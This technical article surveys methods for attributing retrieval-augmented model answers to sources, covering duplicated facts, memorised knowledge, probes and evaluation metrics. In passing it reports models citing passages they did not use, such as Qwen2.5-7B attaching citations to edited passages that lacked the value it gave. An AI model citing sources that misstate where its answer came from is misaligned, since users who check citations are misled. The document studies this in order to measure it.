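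Benchmarks that accept only one location as correct also misjudge systems. On 46 questions with a copy on another page, this scoring understated how often four retrievers ranked a correct page first, by 13 to 24 percentage points. Giving credit for copies reversed 11% of the pairwise rankings among 65 systems that cite their sources. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 9th place to 19th, largely because the original scoring had rewarded systems for citing every marked copy of a fact.

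### Masking one copy and masking them all

Yuan and colleagues then tested how repetition affects attribution by removal. They gave each model six pages, including the page with the marked region, another page with a copy of the fact, and some distracting pages. They used gray boxes to cover either the marked region alone or every known copy of the fact. One model received text instead of page images, with a placeholder for the hidden lines.

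The table shows what happened to answers that were correct before any masking.

| Model (number of answers) | Correct with the marked region masked | Correct with all copies masked | Correct after the first mask but not the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (29) | 86.2% | 31.0% | 55.2% |
| InternVL3-8B (26) | 76.9% | 30.8% | 46.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (32) | 93.8% | 53.1% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, text only (25) | 76.0% | 20.0% | 56.0% |

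For 41% to 56% of the answers, masking only the marked region would make the answer seem independent of the fact, but masking every copy shows that it wasn't. Covering random lines of the same total area changed only 4% to 10% of answers, so the gray boxes themselves can't explain the result.

The samples are small, and the 95% confidence intervals run from 37% to 75% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 23% to 59% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Yuan and colleagues also selected questions with copies and made sure that a copy was in the prompt, so the percentages don't apply to questions in general. But the situation can arise naturally, since an ordinary keyword search returned both pages among its top five for half of the questions with a copy on another page.

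Two of the models also failed a check that Yuan and colleagues had set in advance. On questions without known copies, excluding those the model could answer without the document, masking the marked region should have left at most 20% of answers correct. InternVL3 still answered 20.4% correctly, and GPT-6.1 Sol 28.4%. In most of these cases the fact was still visible somewhere, such as in a picture. Missed copies like these let a model answer correctly under both masks, so they would make the measured effect too small.

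ContextCite had a different problem with the same material. It detected the influence of a repeated fact but divided the credit among the copies. Yuan and colleagues ran it with 128 ablations on the text-only model and compared 24 questions with copies to 44 without. When the fact had copies, the marked text received about a third as much credit, and its best rank averaged 13.0 instead of 2.7. All the copies together received about as much credit as the marked text did when it had no copies.

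An investigator who looks only at the top few sources could miss a decisive fact. Adding up the scores of all the passages that contain the fact would largely solve this, if the investigator knew which passages those were. The individual scores were also unstable: scores from 64 ablations had a correlation of only 0.46 with scores from 128, so the averages are more reliable than any one ranking.

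Repetition can affect which questions end up in a benchmark. DocAttriBench identified the right region for each answer by masking one element at a time, and it filtered out ambiguous cases. Among single-page questions that Yuan and colleagues labeled, it kept 68% of those without copies but only 37% of those with copies. Methods that test one region at a time may therefore look better on this benchmark than on ordinary documents.

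### Finding and masking the copies automatically

Masking every copy is called *set-level masking*. Ordinary documents don't come with a list of copies, so Yuan and colleagues built one automatically:

1. A model reads the region under test, with the question and answer, and writes down the fact it supplies and the key strings, such as numbers and names.
2. A search collects other blocks of text from pages that contain a key string or closely match the fact.
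3. The model checks whether each block establishes the same fact by itself.
4. The investigator masks the original region and every block that passes the check.

For the three models in the main comparison, masking the whole blocks that the automatic method found lowered the share of answers that stayed correct from 76–86% to 32–38%. Masking whole blocks of the copies that Yuan and colleagues had identified in advance lowered it to 20–24%. The automatic method therefore produced about 78% of the drop that masking the known copies did. Masking the same amount of unrelated text had little effect. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the share fell less, from 94% to 69%.

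These results are better than expected given the detector's accuracy. Across whole documents, the detector found only about half of the pages with copies, well short of the 70% target. But the masking test only required it to find copies in the six-page prompt, and it found at least one for 21 of the 29 questions that Qwen2.5-VL had answered correctly.

A cruder method masks every block that contains a key string, without checking what it means. This removed the answer even more often, leaving 8% to 21% of answers correct. It also masked three times the area, and only 27% of the additional blocks were real copies, compared with 61% for the method with checking. In the bridge example, the crude method would mask an unrelated announcement of a council meeting on 14 May. If the answer changed, the investigator couldn't be sure the missing date was the reason.

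Testing one fact at a time also suits questions that need several facts. If the prompt contains a profile of Ada Marsh and two copies of the timetable, the investigator can mask the profile in one test and both timetables in another. Each test would show that the answer depends on the masked fact. Removing only one timetable would not reveal that dependence, because the other copy would remain.

### Which copy did the model read?

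Yuan and colleagues distinguish three questions that a masking experiment can easily confuse. Applied to the council notice, they are:

| Question | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the notice necessary for the answer? | Remove only the notice | No: the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.86 |
| Does the answer depend on the date in the context? | Remove the notice and the news item | Yes: it falls from 0.90 to 0.10 |
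| Did the model read the date from the notice? | No combination of removals can show this | Unknown |

The notice is unnecessary, but that doesn't mean the model ignored it or that a citation to it is wrong. The EVICT system withholds an answer when masking the cited region doesn't change the answer, so it can withhold a correctly cited answer whenever a fact appears twice.

The question of which copy the model read resembles another well-known problem in philosophy. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. Most people would call Suzy's throw the cause. But if we record only who threw and whether the bottle broke, the case looks the same as the two arsonists, because either throw is enough to break the bottle and neither is necessary.

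Halpern resolves the case by adding facts about the mechanism, namely whose rock hit the bottle. Suzy's throw is the cause because, if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, the bottle would have survived without her throw. A table of ablations for the bridge question has no such facts. It shows which passages were in the prompt and how probable the answer was, but not how the date got from a passage into the answer. An investigator would have to look inside the model to find that out.

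There may be no single copy that drove the answer, because a language model can draw on both passages at the same time. Lewis distinguished cases like this, where two processes both reach the effect, from those where one process cuts off the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought the first kind made poor tests for a theory of causation because people have no clear judgements about them.

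Editing one copy doesn't settle the question either, because the model may have used the passages differently before the edit made them disagree. The wording of the original answer can be better evidence. If the answer repeats an unusual phrase that appears only in the notice, the model probably took the phrase from there, though it could still have taken the date from either passage.

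## Answers the model already knows

An investigator can mask every copy of a fact in the prompt, but not what the model learned in training. Suppose someone asks, "When did the Harrow Bridge open?" The history of the bridge (C) gives the year as 1931, and the other two passages don't mention it. If the model hadn't learned the date in training, removing C might lower the probability of "1931" from 0.97 to 0.05. If it had, the probability might fall only to 0.93. C would then have a leave-one-out score of 0.04, even though it states the answer.

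This *parametric knowledge* acts like a redundant source that nobody can remove. Testing more combinations of sources doesn't help, because the knowledge is available in all of them. C's Shapley value would also be 0.04, the whole difference between the full context and an empty one. On ContextCite's logit scale, C's weight without the penalty would be 0.89, compared with 6.42 if the model had no parametric knowledge of the date.

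### The run without context

The simplest check is to remove all the passages at once. If the probability of "1931" stays at 0.93, the model can produce the answer from memory, which explains C's low score. If the probability falls to 0.05 even though removing any one passage had little effect, the passages probably repeat each other.

The system's instructions can complicate this check. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that was instructed to answer only from the context. When given three true but off-topic passages, the model declined to answer in all 147 runs. With no passages and a different instruction, it answered 83.7% of the questions correctly, about six percentage points more than with normal retrieval.

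Under the strict instruction, removing C could make the model decline to answer, which would give C a high score even though the model learned the date in training. An investigator therefore needs the original instruction to see whether the system would still give the answer, and a more permissive one to see whether the model can give it from training alone.

Even a clear result shows only that the model *could* have answered from memory. It may still have read "1931" in the history. To test this, Abbas and colleagues took a value, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the original values without any context. After the edit, it gave the false value in 191 of these cases and kept the original in the other 29. By this test, assuming that all 220 answers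 came from memory would have been wrong for 87% of them.

The best detector Abbas and colleagues tried compares a model's predictions with and without the context at the token where the disputed value appears. Its AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, averaged 0.79 across six models. On Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 0.776, while ContextCite with 64 ablations scored 0.507. But when they looked only at values that Qwen2.5-7B already knew, its AUROC fell to 0.651. Much of the detector's success came from detecting what the model knew, which is easier than detecting whether it used the context.

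### Fine-tuning a model on some of the passages

Developers rarely publish their training data, so it is hard to know which passages a model has already seen. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) controlled what models had seen by fine-tuning them on one set of documents and holding out another.

The researchers used 1,987 multiple-choice cybersecurity questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. For each question, they retrieved candidate passages from the documents used for fine-tuning and from the documents they had kept out, and GPT-4o chose the three most relevant from each set. They then shuffled the six passages and had GPT-4o join them into one readable document, with a record of where each passage came from.

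They then compared ContextCite, TokenShapley, AttriBoT and TracLLM on Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B. Fine-tuning raised accuracy without any context from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3 8B.

Scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM fell after fine-tuning, as expected of methods that measure changes in the answer's log-probability. TokenShapley never removes a passage, and its scores changed only slightly.

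#### Ranking consistency

Trinh and colleagues tested whether a method ranks the six passages in the same order before and after fine-tuning. They used rank-biased overlap, which calculates the proportion of passages that the two rankings share in their top one, top two, top three, and so on. It then averages these proportions, giving each one half the weight of the one before, so half the score depends on whether both rankings put the same passage first.

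| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

Identical rankings would score 1, and two random rankings of six passages would score about 0.33 on average, so the lowest results are barely better than chance. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the rankings depend on the model's prior knowledge as well as on the context.

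That seems right, but the measure doesn't show how much of the change comes from the new knowledge. Once a model knows an answer, removing any passage may have so little effect that the ranking is mostly noise. Fine-tuning can also change a model in other ways, and fine-tuning a second copy on unrelated documents would show how much those changes affect the rankings.

#### Source separation

Trinh and colleagues also tested whether attribution scores reveal which passages came from the fine-tuning documents. They included only questions that a model answered correctly without context after fine-tuning but not before. They used the scores to label each passage as already learned or new, and measured the proportion of correct labels.

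For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, a passage counted as new if it had at least an equal share of the positive credit (one sixth for six passages). For ContextCite and TracLLM, the threshold also increased with how well the model could reproduce its answer without context.

Random labels would be right half the time, and the best result was about 0.52, for TokenShapley on Llama. The choice of threshold doesn't explain the low scores, because on the two 8-billion-parameter models they stayed close to chance at every threshold.

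I don't think this result shows that the scores are wrong about what the models used. The correct labels record where a passage came from, not whether the model relied on it. Because the test includes only questions the model can answer from memory, the model may not need any of the six passages. Removing a new passage would then have as little effect as removing one the model had already learned, and no method based on removal could tell them apart. The model could also read an answer from a passage even if it had seen that passage in training.

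#### Fine-tuning as a stand-in for pretraining

Fine-tuning gives researchers control over what a model learns, but it differs from pretraining, where the same fact may appear in many documents and wordings. Trinh and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and made three passes over a narrow collection of documents. Knowledge acquired this way may affect answers differently from knowledge acquired in pretraining. They recommend repeating the test with other fine-tuning methods and settings.

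The "new" passages may not have been entirely new either. Before fine-tuning, the models scored well above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so they had learned some of the material in pretraining. The paper also describes the questions and answers as coming from the training set. If the models trained on those directly, they could have learned the answers without learning the passages.

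### Is the low score a mistake?

Trinh and colleagues consider it a failure when a supporting passage gets a low score because the model's weights already encode the fact. They distinguish what a passage's text contributes from what the knowledge in it contributes. In their view, a good method should give a passage a high score if it helps the model reach the correct answer, whether or not the weights encode the same knowledge.

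By contrast, Cohen-Wang and colleagues want ContextCite to credit no source when a model answers from its training and not from the context. They acknowledge that users may find this unintuitive when a passage plainly supports the answer.

Trinh and colleagues use pandas, a Python library for working with tables, to illustrate the problem. Suppose a programmer asks whether the command df.append() works in version 1.5. The retrieved documentation says that it works in all 1.x versions, and the model answers "Yes". The probabilities below are invented.

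| Documentation passage | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.96 |
| Removed | 0.94 |
| Edited to say that the command stopped working in version 1.0 | 0.20 |

The passage's leave-one-out score is 0.02. That is the right score for deciding whether to drop the passage from the prompt, since the model would almost certainly still answer "Yes" without it. But the score would mislead a programmer who wanted to check the answer, because the passage is the evidence they need. A system that showed users only high-scoring passages would hide this one.

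To check the answer, the programmer needs corroborative attribution. Trinh and colleagues say they use the contributive definition, but a score that stays the same whatever the model knows can't measure a passage's effect on that model. Measuring the passage's effect on a model that hasn't learned the fact would show how useful the passage is to that model, but not what caused the original model's answer.

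The 0.02 correctly measures the effect of removing the passage. It doesn't show that the model answered from memory, though Cohen-Wang and colleagues' explanation might suggest that. The model may have read the documentation and had its memory only as a backup. In the last row of the table, editing the passage changes the answer, so the answer depends on what the passage says even though it doesn't depend on the passage being there.

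### Invented facts

One way to avoid the problem is to ask about things the model can't have learned, as Nematov and colleagues did with their questions about fictional places. Older benchmarks are unreliable for this. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) point out in *SynthWorlds* that MuSiQue, a 2021 benchmark, was designed to be unanswerable without its documents. Llama-3.3-70B now has an F1 score of more than 26% on its questions without them.

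Gu and colleagues built two versions of a collection of more than 6,000 documents, one with real names and one with invented names. The facts have the same structure in both. In the invented version, for example, Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. Models did better with the real names. Retrieval reduced the gap but didn't close it, so a model's memory can still help when the relevant documents are available.

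In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect when the text was already in the prompt. They took 100 introductions to Wikipedia articles, wrote 12 questions about each, and made ten versions of each introduction with invented names, dates and numbers. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the text, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points for all nine models tested.

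Only 1.0% to 3.2% of the models' wrong answers to these questions matched the original fact, so the models weren't simply repeating the real answers. Familiarity with the subject seems to help them reason about a text in some less direct way. A test on invented facts can show that the answer had to come from the context, but the model may handle the text somewhat differently from a familiar one.

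Replacing only some of the details causes a different problem. Accuracy generally fell as the proportion of replaced details rose towards 50%, then partly recovered as it approached 100%. Tighidet and colleagues attribute the dip to the altered text conflicting with what the models had learned about the remaining names. An investigator who renamed the Harrow Bridge but kept its real architect and river could see a similar drop in accuracy.

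### Edited facts that contradict memory

Invented facts are useful for testing a method, but they can't be used to explain an answer about a real bridge. To explain that answer, the investigator can edit the real passage to contradict the model's memory, for example by changing "1931" to "1934". If the model still answers "1931", it is probably relying on memory.

In Abbas and colleagues' main test, 1.2% to 15.7% of classifiable answers kept the original value, depending on the model. Qwen2.5-7B kept it for 35 claims and attached a citation each time, although none of the edited passages contained that value.

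The results depended heavily on the size of the edit. This table shows how often two models kept the original value:

| Change to the year | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model is more likely to reject a date that is obviously wrong, so a small, plausible change is a better test. The edit also has to change the value everywhere it appears. Abbas and colleagues at first left passage titles unchanged, and Qwen2.5-7B appeared to answer from memory 18.7% of the time. When they also edited the titles and excluded questions that contained the value, the rate fell to 8.2%.

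In about a quarter of its cases, Qwen2.5-14B produced an answer that fits neither category, giving both the false value and the one from memory, with a note that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as following the context, but three annotators who judged a sample of this model's answers often classified such cases as coming from memory.

Even a clear test result doesn't establish where the original answer came from. If the answer changes to 1934 after the edit, the model may still have produced 1931 from memory and switched to the passage only because the two disagreed. If the answer stays 1931, the model may still have taken that date from the original passage and not used the edited one. The test shows which source the model follows when memory and passage conflict, but in ordinary use they usually agree.

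### Reading the source from internal activity

An investigator with access to a model's weights can use a *probe* to look for evidence without creating a conflict. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained probes to predict whether an answer came from memory or from the context.

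They built their training data, called AttriWiki, from 20,000 Wikipedia pages:

1. GPT-4o-mini chose up to three names from each passage.
2. The researchers tested whether the target model could recall each name without the passage, using three differently worded prompts.
3. If the model recalled the name in any of these tests, they deleted it from the passage, so that the model would have to use its memory.
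4. If the model never recalled the name, they left it in the passage and deleted a different name, so that the deletion itself wouldn't give away the category.
5. They added the start of a sentence that called for the name, let the model complete it, and recorded its hidden states.

This produced between 24,000 and 27,000 examples each for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The best probes used the hidden states at the last token of the name and had a macro-F1 (the average F1 for the two categories) of 0.95 to 0.96. A simpler linear probe that used the first token of the answer scored 0.91 to 0.92.

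Differences in wording could explain part of this success, since famous subjects tend to appear in different kinds of passages. Classifiers given only the text scored 0.65 to 0.68, so wording provides some information, but much less than the hidden states. Without further training, the linear probe was also 92% to more than 99% accurate on two existing question sets, one that required memory and one that required the context.

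The greater concern is that the name appears in the prompt in every context example and in none of the memory examples. A probe could therefore learn to detect whether the answer is *present* in the prompt instead of whether the model *used* it. Brink and colleagues ran three tests of shortcuts like this:

| What the prompt contained | Result |
|---|---|
| An unrelated passage that happened to include the answer | Accuracy was 0.724 for the linear probe and 0.541 for a small neural network |
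| An irrelevant passage, for a fact the model knew | The probe attributed 92% of answers to memory |
| A passage with the answer, for a fact the model knew | The probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the context |

The most revealing test uses an unrelated passage that contains the answer. The neural network did little better than chance on it, so it had probably learned to look for a repeated name. The linear probe did better but was still wrong more than a quarter of the time. The test with irrelevant passages shows only that the probe doesn't classify every prompt with a passage as using the context.

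The last row is the most important case for RAG, because the model could have used either source. Brink and colleagues conclude that models usually rely on the context when both are available. Abbas and colleagues similarly found that Qwen2.5-7B usually followed an edited passage even when it knew the original fact. But nobody knows the correct labels for these cases, and a probe that only detected whether the answer was in the prompt would also choose "context" nearly every time.

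Some evidence suggests that the probes track more than whether an answer is present. When a model knew a fact but was given an irrelevant passage, its error rate was up to about 70% higher if the probe attributed the answer to the context. When the model needed the passage, it made about 30% more errors if the probe attributed the answer to memory.

The probes also worked on prompts that contradicted the models' memory, with macro-F1 scores of 0.77 to 0.81, although they had never trained on such conflicts. Results varied by subject. For Mistral, the score was 0.84 on geographical facts but only 0.37 on facts about companies and their products, which were almost absent from the training data.

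Each model needs its own probe, and an update to the model may require a new one. Once trained, a probe adds almost no computation, because the model produces the hidden states anyway. But it shows only whether an answer came from the model's memory or from the context. If it attributed "14 May" to the context, the investigator would still not know whether the model had used the council notice or the news item.

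## Checking whether the attributions are right

There are no known correct attribution scores to compare a method's scores against. People can mark the passages that support "14 May", but their marks don't show which passages the model used. Most researchers therefore test a method by removing sources again. They either remove the sources it ranked highest and measure how far the answer's log-probability falls (the top-k drop), or remove random sets of sources and check whether the scores predict the resulting log-probabilities (the linear datamodeling score, or LDS).

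### Grading removals with more removals

This kind of grading is partly circular. Leave-one-out ranks sources by how much the log-probability falls when each one is removed, and the top-1 drop measures that fall for the top-ranked source. Exact leave-one-out therefore always gets the best possible result at k = 1. Similarly, ContextCite fits a linear model to random ablations, and the LDS tests how well a sum of scores predicts the effects of random ablations. Trinh and colleagues argue that these measures tend to favour methods built on the same assumptions.

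The measures can also repeat the methods' errors. If deleting a sentence breaks a reference and makes the model decline to answer, that sentence gets a high score even if it doesn't contain the date. Computing the top-k drop deletes the same sentence and gives the same large fall, which a reader could mistake for confirmation that the sentence supplied the date. Likewise, a passage gets a low score if it states a fact the model can produce without it, and removing the passage again will seem to confirm that it didn't matter.

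In July 2026, Trinh and colleagues proposed grading methods by whether the model answers correctly. They run the model, before any fine-tuning, with no context, with the full context, without the k highest-scoring passages, and with only those passages. If the gain is the accuracy with the full context minus the accuracy with none, then

sufficiency = (accuracy with only the top k − accuracy with no context) / gain

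necessity = (accuracy with the full context − accuracy without the top k) / gain.

The task-accuracy score is the square root of the product of sufficiency and necessity. Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly with no context, 80% with the full context, 70% with only the top three passages and 60% without them. Sufficiency is 0.75, necessity is 0.50 and the score is about 0.61. A second, combined score also accounts for how consistently the method ranks passages before and after fine-tuning.

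These are the results for Qwen3 8B with k = 3. The first two columns come from HotpotQA and the last two from the cybersecurity questions that Trinh and colleagues used to study prior knowledge.

| Method | Top-3 drop | LDS | Task-accuracy score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriBoT | 121.9 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| TracLLM | 119.8 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| ContextCite | 81.7 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
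| TokenShapley | 9.9 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

AttriBoT has the largest drop but the lowest combined score, while TokenShapley is last on both removal measures and first on the combined score.

The reversal is smaller than it looks. Some of it could come from using different questions. TokenShapley also ranks first because of its consistency, while TracLLM scores higher on task accuracy alone, 0.65 to 0.53. TracLLM had the highest task-accuracy score in seven of the nine combinations of model and k.

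Some figures are also coarse. With Llama 3 8B, every sufficiency and necessity figure for ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM is a multiple of one eighth, allowing for rounding. Either the context raised accuracy on very few questions, or Trinh and colleagues rounded the accuracies before dividing. In both cases, small differences between methods mean little.

One of the removal results is also odd. With the same Llama model on HotpotQA, ContextCite had a top-1 drop of 41.7 and AttriBoT only 23.3. Exact leave-one-out can't have a smaller top-1 drop than ContextCite, so AttriBoT's approximations, or some difference in how the researchers ran the methods, must have had a large effect.

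More fundamentally, the task-accuracy score still depends on removing passages. It differs only in measuring the number of correct answers instead of the probability of the original answer. This makes it a poor guide to what caused a wrong answer. If the model misreads the notice and answers "14 March", the notice caused the answer, but removing it can't make the answer less correct.

### Predicting removals the method hasn't seen

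Circularity matters less if an attribution score is a prediction about what happens when sources are removed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues take this view, judging a context attribution method by how well it predicts the effect of including or leaving out sources. Testing such predictions by removing sources is no more circular than checking a weather forecast against the weather, provided that the test uses removals that were not used to compute the scores.

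The LDS tests a method on new ablations. A context of 98 sentences has about 3 × 10^29 possible ablations, so a fresh random sample will almost certainly contain none of those used to fit the method. A method fitted to only 32 ablations of that context can match all 32 results and still predict new ones badly. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that LASSO predicted the results of held-out ablations better than ordinary regression did when both were fitted to a small sample.

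A high LDS is therefore evidence that the scores predict the effect of removing sources, but mainly for removals like those in the test. Random ablations keep about half the sources. With ten passages, only about 1% of ablations keep nine or more, so the LDS provides little evidence about deleting one passage from the full prompt. An administrator who plans to delete single passages should test the scores on single deletions.

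The LDS also doesn't show what the model relied on when every source was present. If removing a source has side effects, such as a broken reference, a method that predicts those side effects will score well. A stricter test uses a different kind of perturbation. If scores from deletions also predict which edited dates the model will repeat, they probably measure more than the effects of missing text.

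### Planting a source that controls the answer

Planting a source known to control the answer comes closer to providing a correct attribution to check against. In 2024, ContextCite ranked injected instructions first more than 95% of the time.

It did less well in Wang and colleagues' TracLLM experiment, where it had to find five interchangeable copies of an instruction.

Planting an ordinary false fact works similarly. An investigator could add a passage to the bridge prompt that gives the reopening date as 3 June, run the model, and keep the case only if the answer changes to "3 June". No other passage contains that date, so the added passage almost certainly caused the answer, and a good attribution method should rank that passage first.

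A program that searched the prompt for "3 June" would also pass. A better test is to add a source that determines the answer without containing it, such as a passage that reads, "Dates in bridge notices are one week too early." If the model then answers "21 May", a text search would find nothing, because no passage contains that date. The model must have combined the correction with a date from the notice or the news item, or made a lucky error. Removing the correction should change the answer back to "14 May".

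Even this version tests an unusually clear case. A planted source has a strong effect that the investigator has already confirmed, while ordinary passages may have weak effects or repeat each other. A method should at least succeed with planted sources, but that success doesn't show how accurate its scores are on everyday prompts.

### Using attributions to check and improve answers

Another approach is to check whether attributions are useful for something else. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used ContextCite to find injected instructions, verify answers and prune the context.

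They reasoned that a statement is less likely to be accurate if the sources that caused it don't support it. To verify one of Llama-3-8B's answers, they gave the model the sources that ContextCite had ranked highest for that answer and asked whether these showed that it was correct. They used the probability of "yes" as the verification score. In the misreading case, the top source would be the line "closed on 14 March, reopens on 14 May". With only that line to check, the model might give "yes" a low probability because the line doesn't support "14 March".

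"Counterfactual Perturbation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation" tested its attributions on 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions. The scores separated correct answers from incorrect ones substantially better when the model was given only the top sources than when it was given the whole context.

In the pruning test, the model answered once, ContextCite identified the top sources, and the model answered again from those alone. The test kept between 2 and 16 sources on HotpotQA and between 8 and 128 on Natural Questions. The average F1 score improved on both datasets, probably because models often struggle to use relevant information in a long context.

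These results show that the attributions are useful, but not that they correctly identify which sources caused the answer. Both comparisons used the whole context as the baseline, so some of the benefit may come from giving the model less text. A fairer baseline would be the same number of sentences, chosen by similarity to the question. If those sentences helped as much, the results would show only that ContextCite finds relevant text.

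Pruning at least keeps the original sentences, so a reader can still look them up. Some systems instead summarise the retrieved text before the model reads it. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mody, 2026) measured how this affects citations. Qwen2.5-7B answered 944 questions from compressed text and cited the parts it had used. A separate model then judged whether the cited text supported each statement.

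| Compression method | Citation precision against the compressed text | Citation precision against the original sources |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting whole sentences | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Writing a summary (RECOMP) | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Dropping individual words (LLMLingua-2) | 0.53 | 0.10 |

The two low figures partly reflect how Mody matched compressed text to its sources. The procedure checked the ten source snippets with the most similar wording and accepted any that supported the text on its own. It found a match for an average of only 41% of RECOMP's summaries, and the other citations scored zero. A summary that combined two snippets could go unmatched even if it was accurate. The same judging model chose the matches and scored the citations, so its errors could affect both steps.

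The results concern support, but summaries create a similar problem for causal attribution. Removing a sentence from a summary shows whether the answer depended on that sentence, but it doesn't show which retrieved passage the sentence came from. To test the council notice in a system that summarizes passages before answering, the investigator has to remove the notice before the summary is written, then generate both the summary and the answer again.

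### Withholding answers that survive masking

Kotte (2026) uses perturbation to decide whether to show an answer. In *EVICT*, a model answers a question about a document image and points to the region that supports its answer. The system masks that region and runs the model on the same question again. If the answer stays the same, the system withholds it, on the assumption that the answer didn't depend on the evidence the model cited.

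Yuan and colleagues estimated how often this rule would withhold correct answers, assuming that the model had cited the region marked in the benchmark. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rule would withhold 86.2% of correct answers when the supporting fact also appeared elsewhere in the prompt, and 15.7% when it didn't. If the fact appeared elsewhere for a fifth of correct answers, the rule would withhold about 30% of all correct answers.

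Kotte lists duplicated evidence as a case where the test fails, and warns against using it for questions about charts, where most answers that survive masking are correct. It is less clear how well the test works with a model's own citations. Yuan and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-VL, but only 18% of the 99 usable boxes the model drew overlapped the relevant fact, so the results mostly reflected its failure to point to the right place.

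The rule can also fail in the opposite way, by letting a wrong answer through. If the model misreads the notice, answers "14 March" and cites the right line, masking that line will probably change the answer, and EVICT would then show the wrong answer to the user. A changed answer is evidence that the model depended on the region, but it doesn't show whether the model read the region correctly.

*EviScope* (2026) tests whether a model declines to answer when its supporting evidence is removed. It takes 40 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and pairs each with four contexts: one with sufficient evidence, one with irrelevant passages added, one with the supporting evidence removed, and one with conflicting evidence. A well-grounded system should answer in the first two cases and decline to answer in the third.

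A prompt with more detailed instructions about evidence could do worse than a simpler one on both open models tested. A stronger commercial model was better at detecting conflicts but still missed some. The test had only 40 questions, so each one changes a percentage by 2.5 points. The design is useful because it tests the same question under several changes, whereas EVICT relies on a single mask.

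### Comparing removals with a model's own citations

A model's citations are another set of attributions to compare with the results of removing documents. Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the model used the document to generate the statement, so a citation can be correct without being faithful.

A citation can disagree with the removal test and still be faithful. The news item repeats the date in the council notice, so removing the notice barely changes the answer, but a model that cites the notice may still have used it.

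SelfCite, which scores citations by necessity and sufficiency, uses removals to train a model to cite better. The procedure has three steps:

1. The model writes several possible citations for a statement.
2. Each citation gets the sum of its two scores as a reward, which compares the cited text alone with everything else.
3. Training then makes the model more likely to write the citations with high rewards.

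The same reward can be used to choose the best citation without any training. SelfCite raised citation F1 by up to 5.3 points on LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of long-document questions. This is independent evidence for the reward, because the benchmark measures whether the cited text supports the statement and doesn't use removals.

Trinh and colleagues warn that such a reward can mislead when the model has already learned the fact in training. For example, only the history (C) gives the year the Harrow Bridge opened. If the model hasn't learned the year, the probability of "1931" is 0.97 with C and 0.05 without it. Citing C then gets a reward of ln(0.97 / 0.05) = 2.97, while citing the irrelevant council notice gets −2.97. If the model has learned the year, the probability without C is 0.93, and the rewards are 0.04 and −0.04. The right citation still gets the higher reward, but the difference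 is so small that a slight change in wording could reverse the order.

If a model trained on removals cites the same passages that a removal test picks out, the match is partly a result of that training. It shows that the training worked, but adds little independent evidence that the removal test is right.

### How one model decides to cite

Faithfulness concerns what happens inside the model, which van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined in *How Do LLMs Cite?* They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct short factual questions, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a document containing the answer in the prompt and once with an unrelated sentence of the same structure. They told the model to add a citation only if it had used the document.

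They then used *activation patching*, which copies part of the model's internal activity from one run into the other. After each copy, they compared the logits of two possible next tokens, the bracket that opens a citation and the full stop that ends the sentence. With L for the difference between those logits, the score of a component is

(L after patching − L with the unrelated document) / (L with the relevant document − L with the unrelated document).

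Suppose L is 4 with the relevant document and −6 with the unrelated one. If copying one component's activity from the first run into the second raises L from −6 to −1, that component scores 0.5, because copying it restores half the difference.

Whether the model cited the document depended heavily on matching names. Early in processing, the model's activity at the word "Uganda" in the question came to reflect whether the same name had appeared in the document. The question was identical in both runs, but changing the activity at that word alone was enough to restore or break the citation. Many components in the middle layers then contributed. Disrupting one attention head removed more than 60% of the citation behaviour, although no head could produce a citation on its own.

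Van Dort and Heuss expected the model's representation of the answer, "Kampala", to be central if citations were faithful, but it wasn't among the most decisive parts. They suggest that the model may use a separate process to decide whether to cite, which runs alongside answering the question.

The researchers checked whether they had found the right components by strengthening or weakening them. Increasing the components' output by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations, and reducing the output of a more strictly selected set by 40% removed 9 of 13 incorrect citations. The same components also mattered in prompts with several documents, but the gains there were small in absolute terms. On 6,808 HotpotQA questions, the share of answers that cited exactly the required documents rose from 0.1% to 2.4%.

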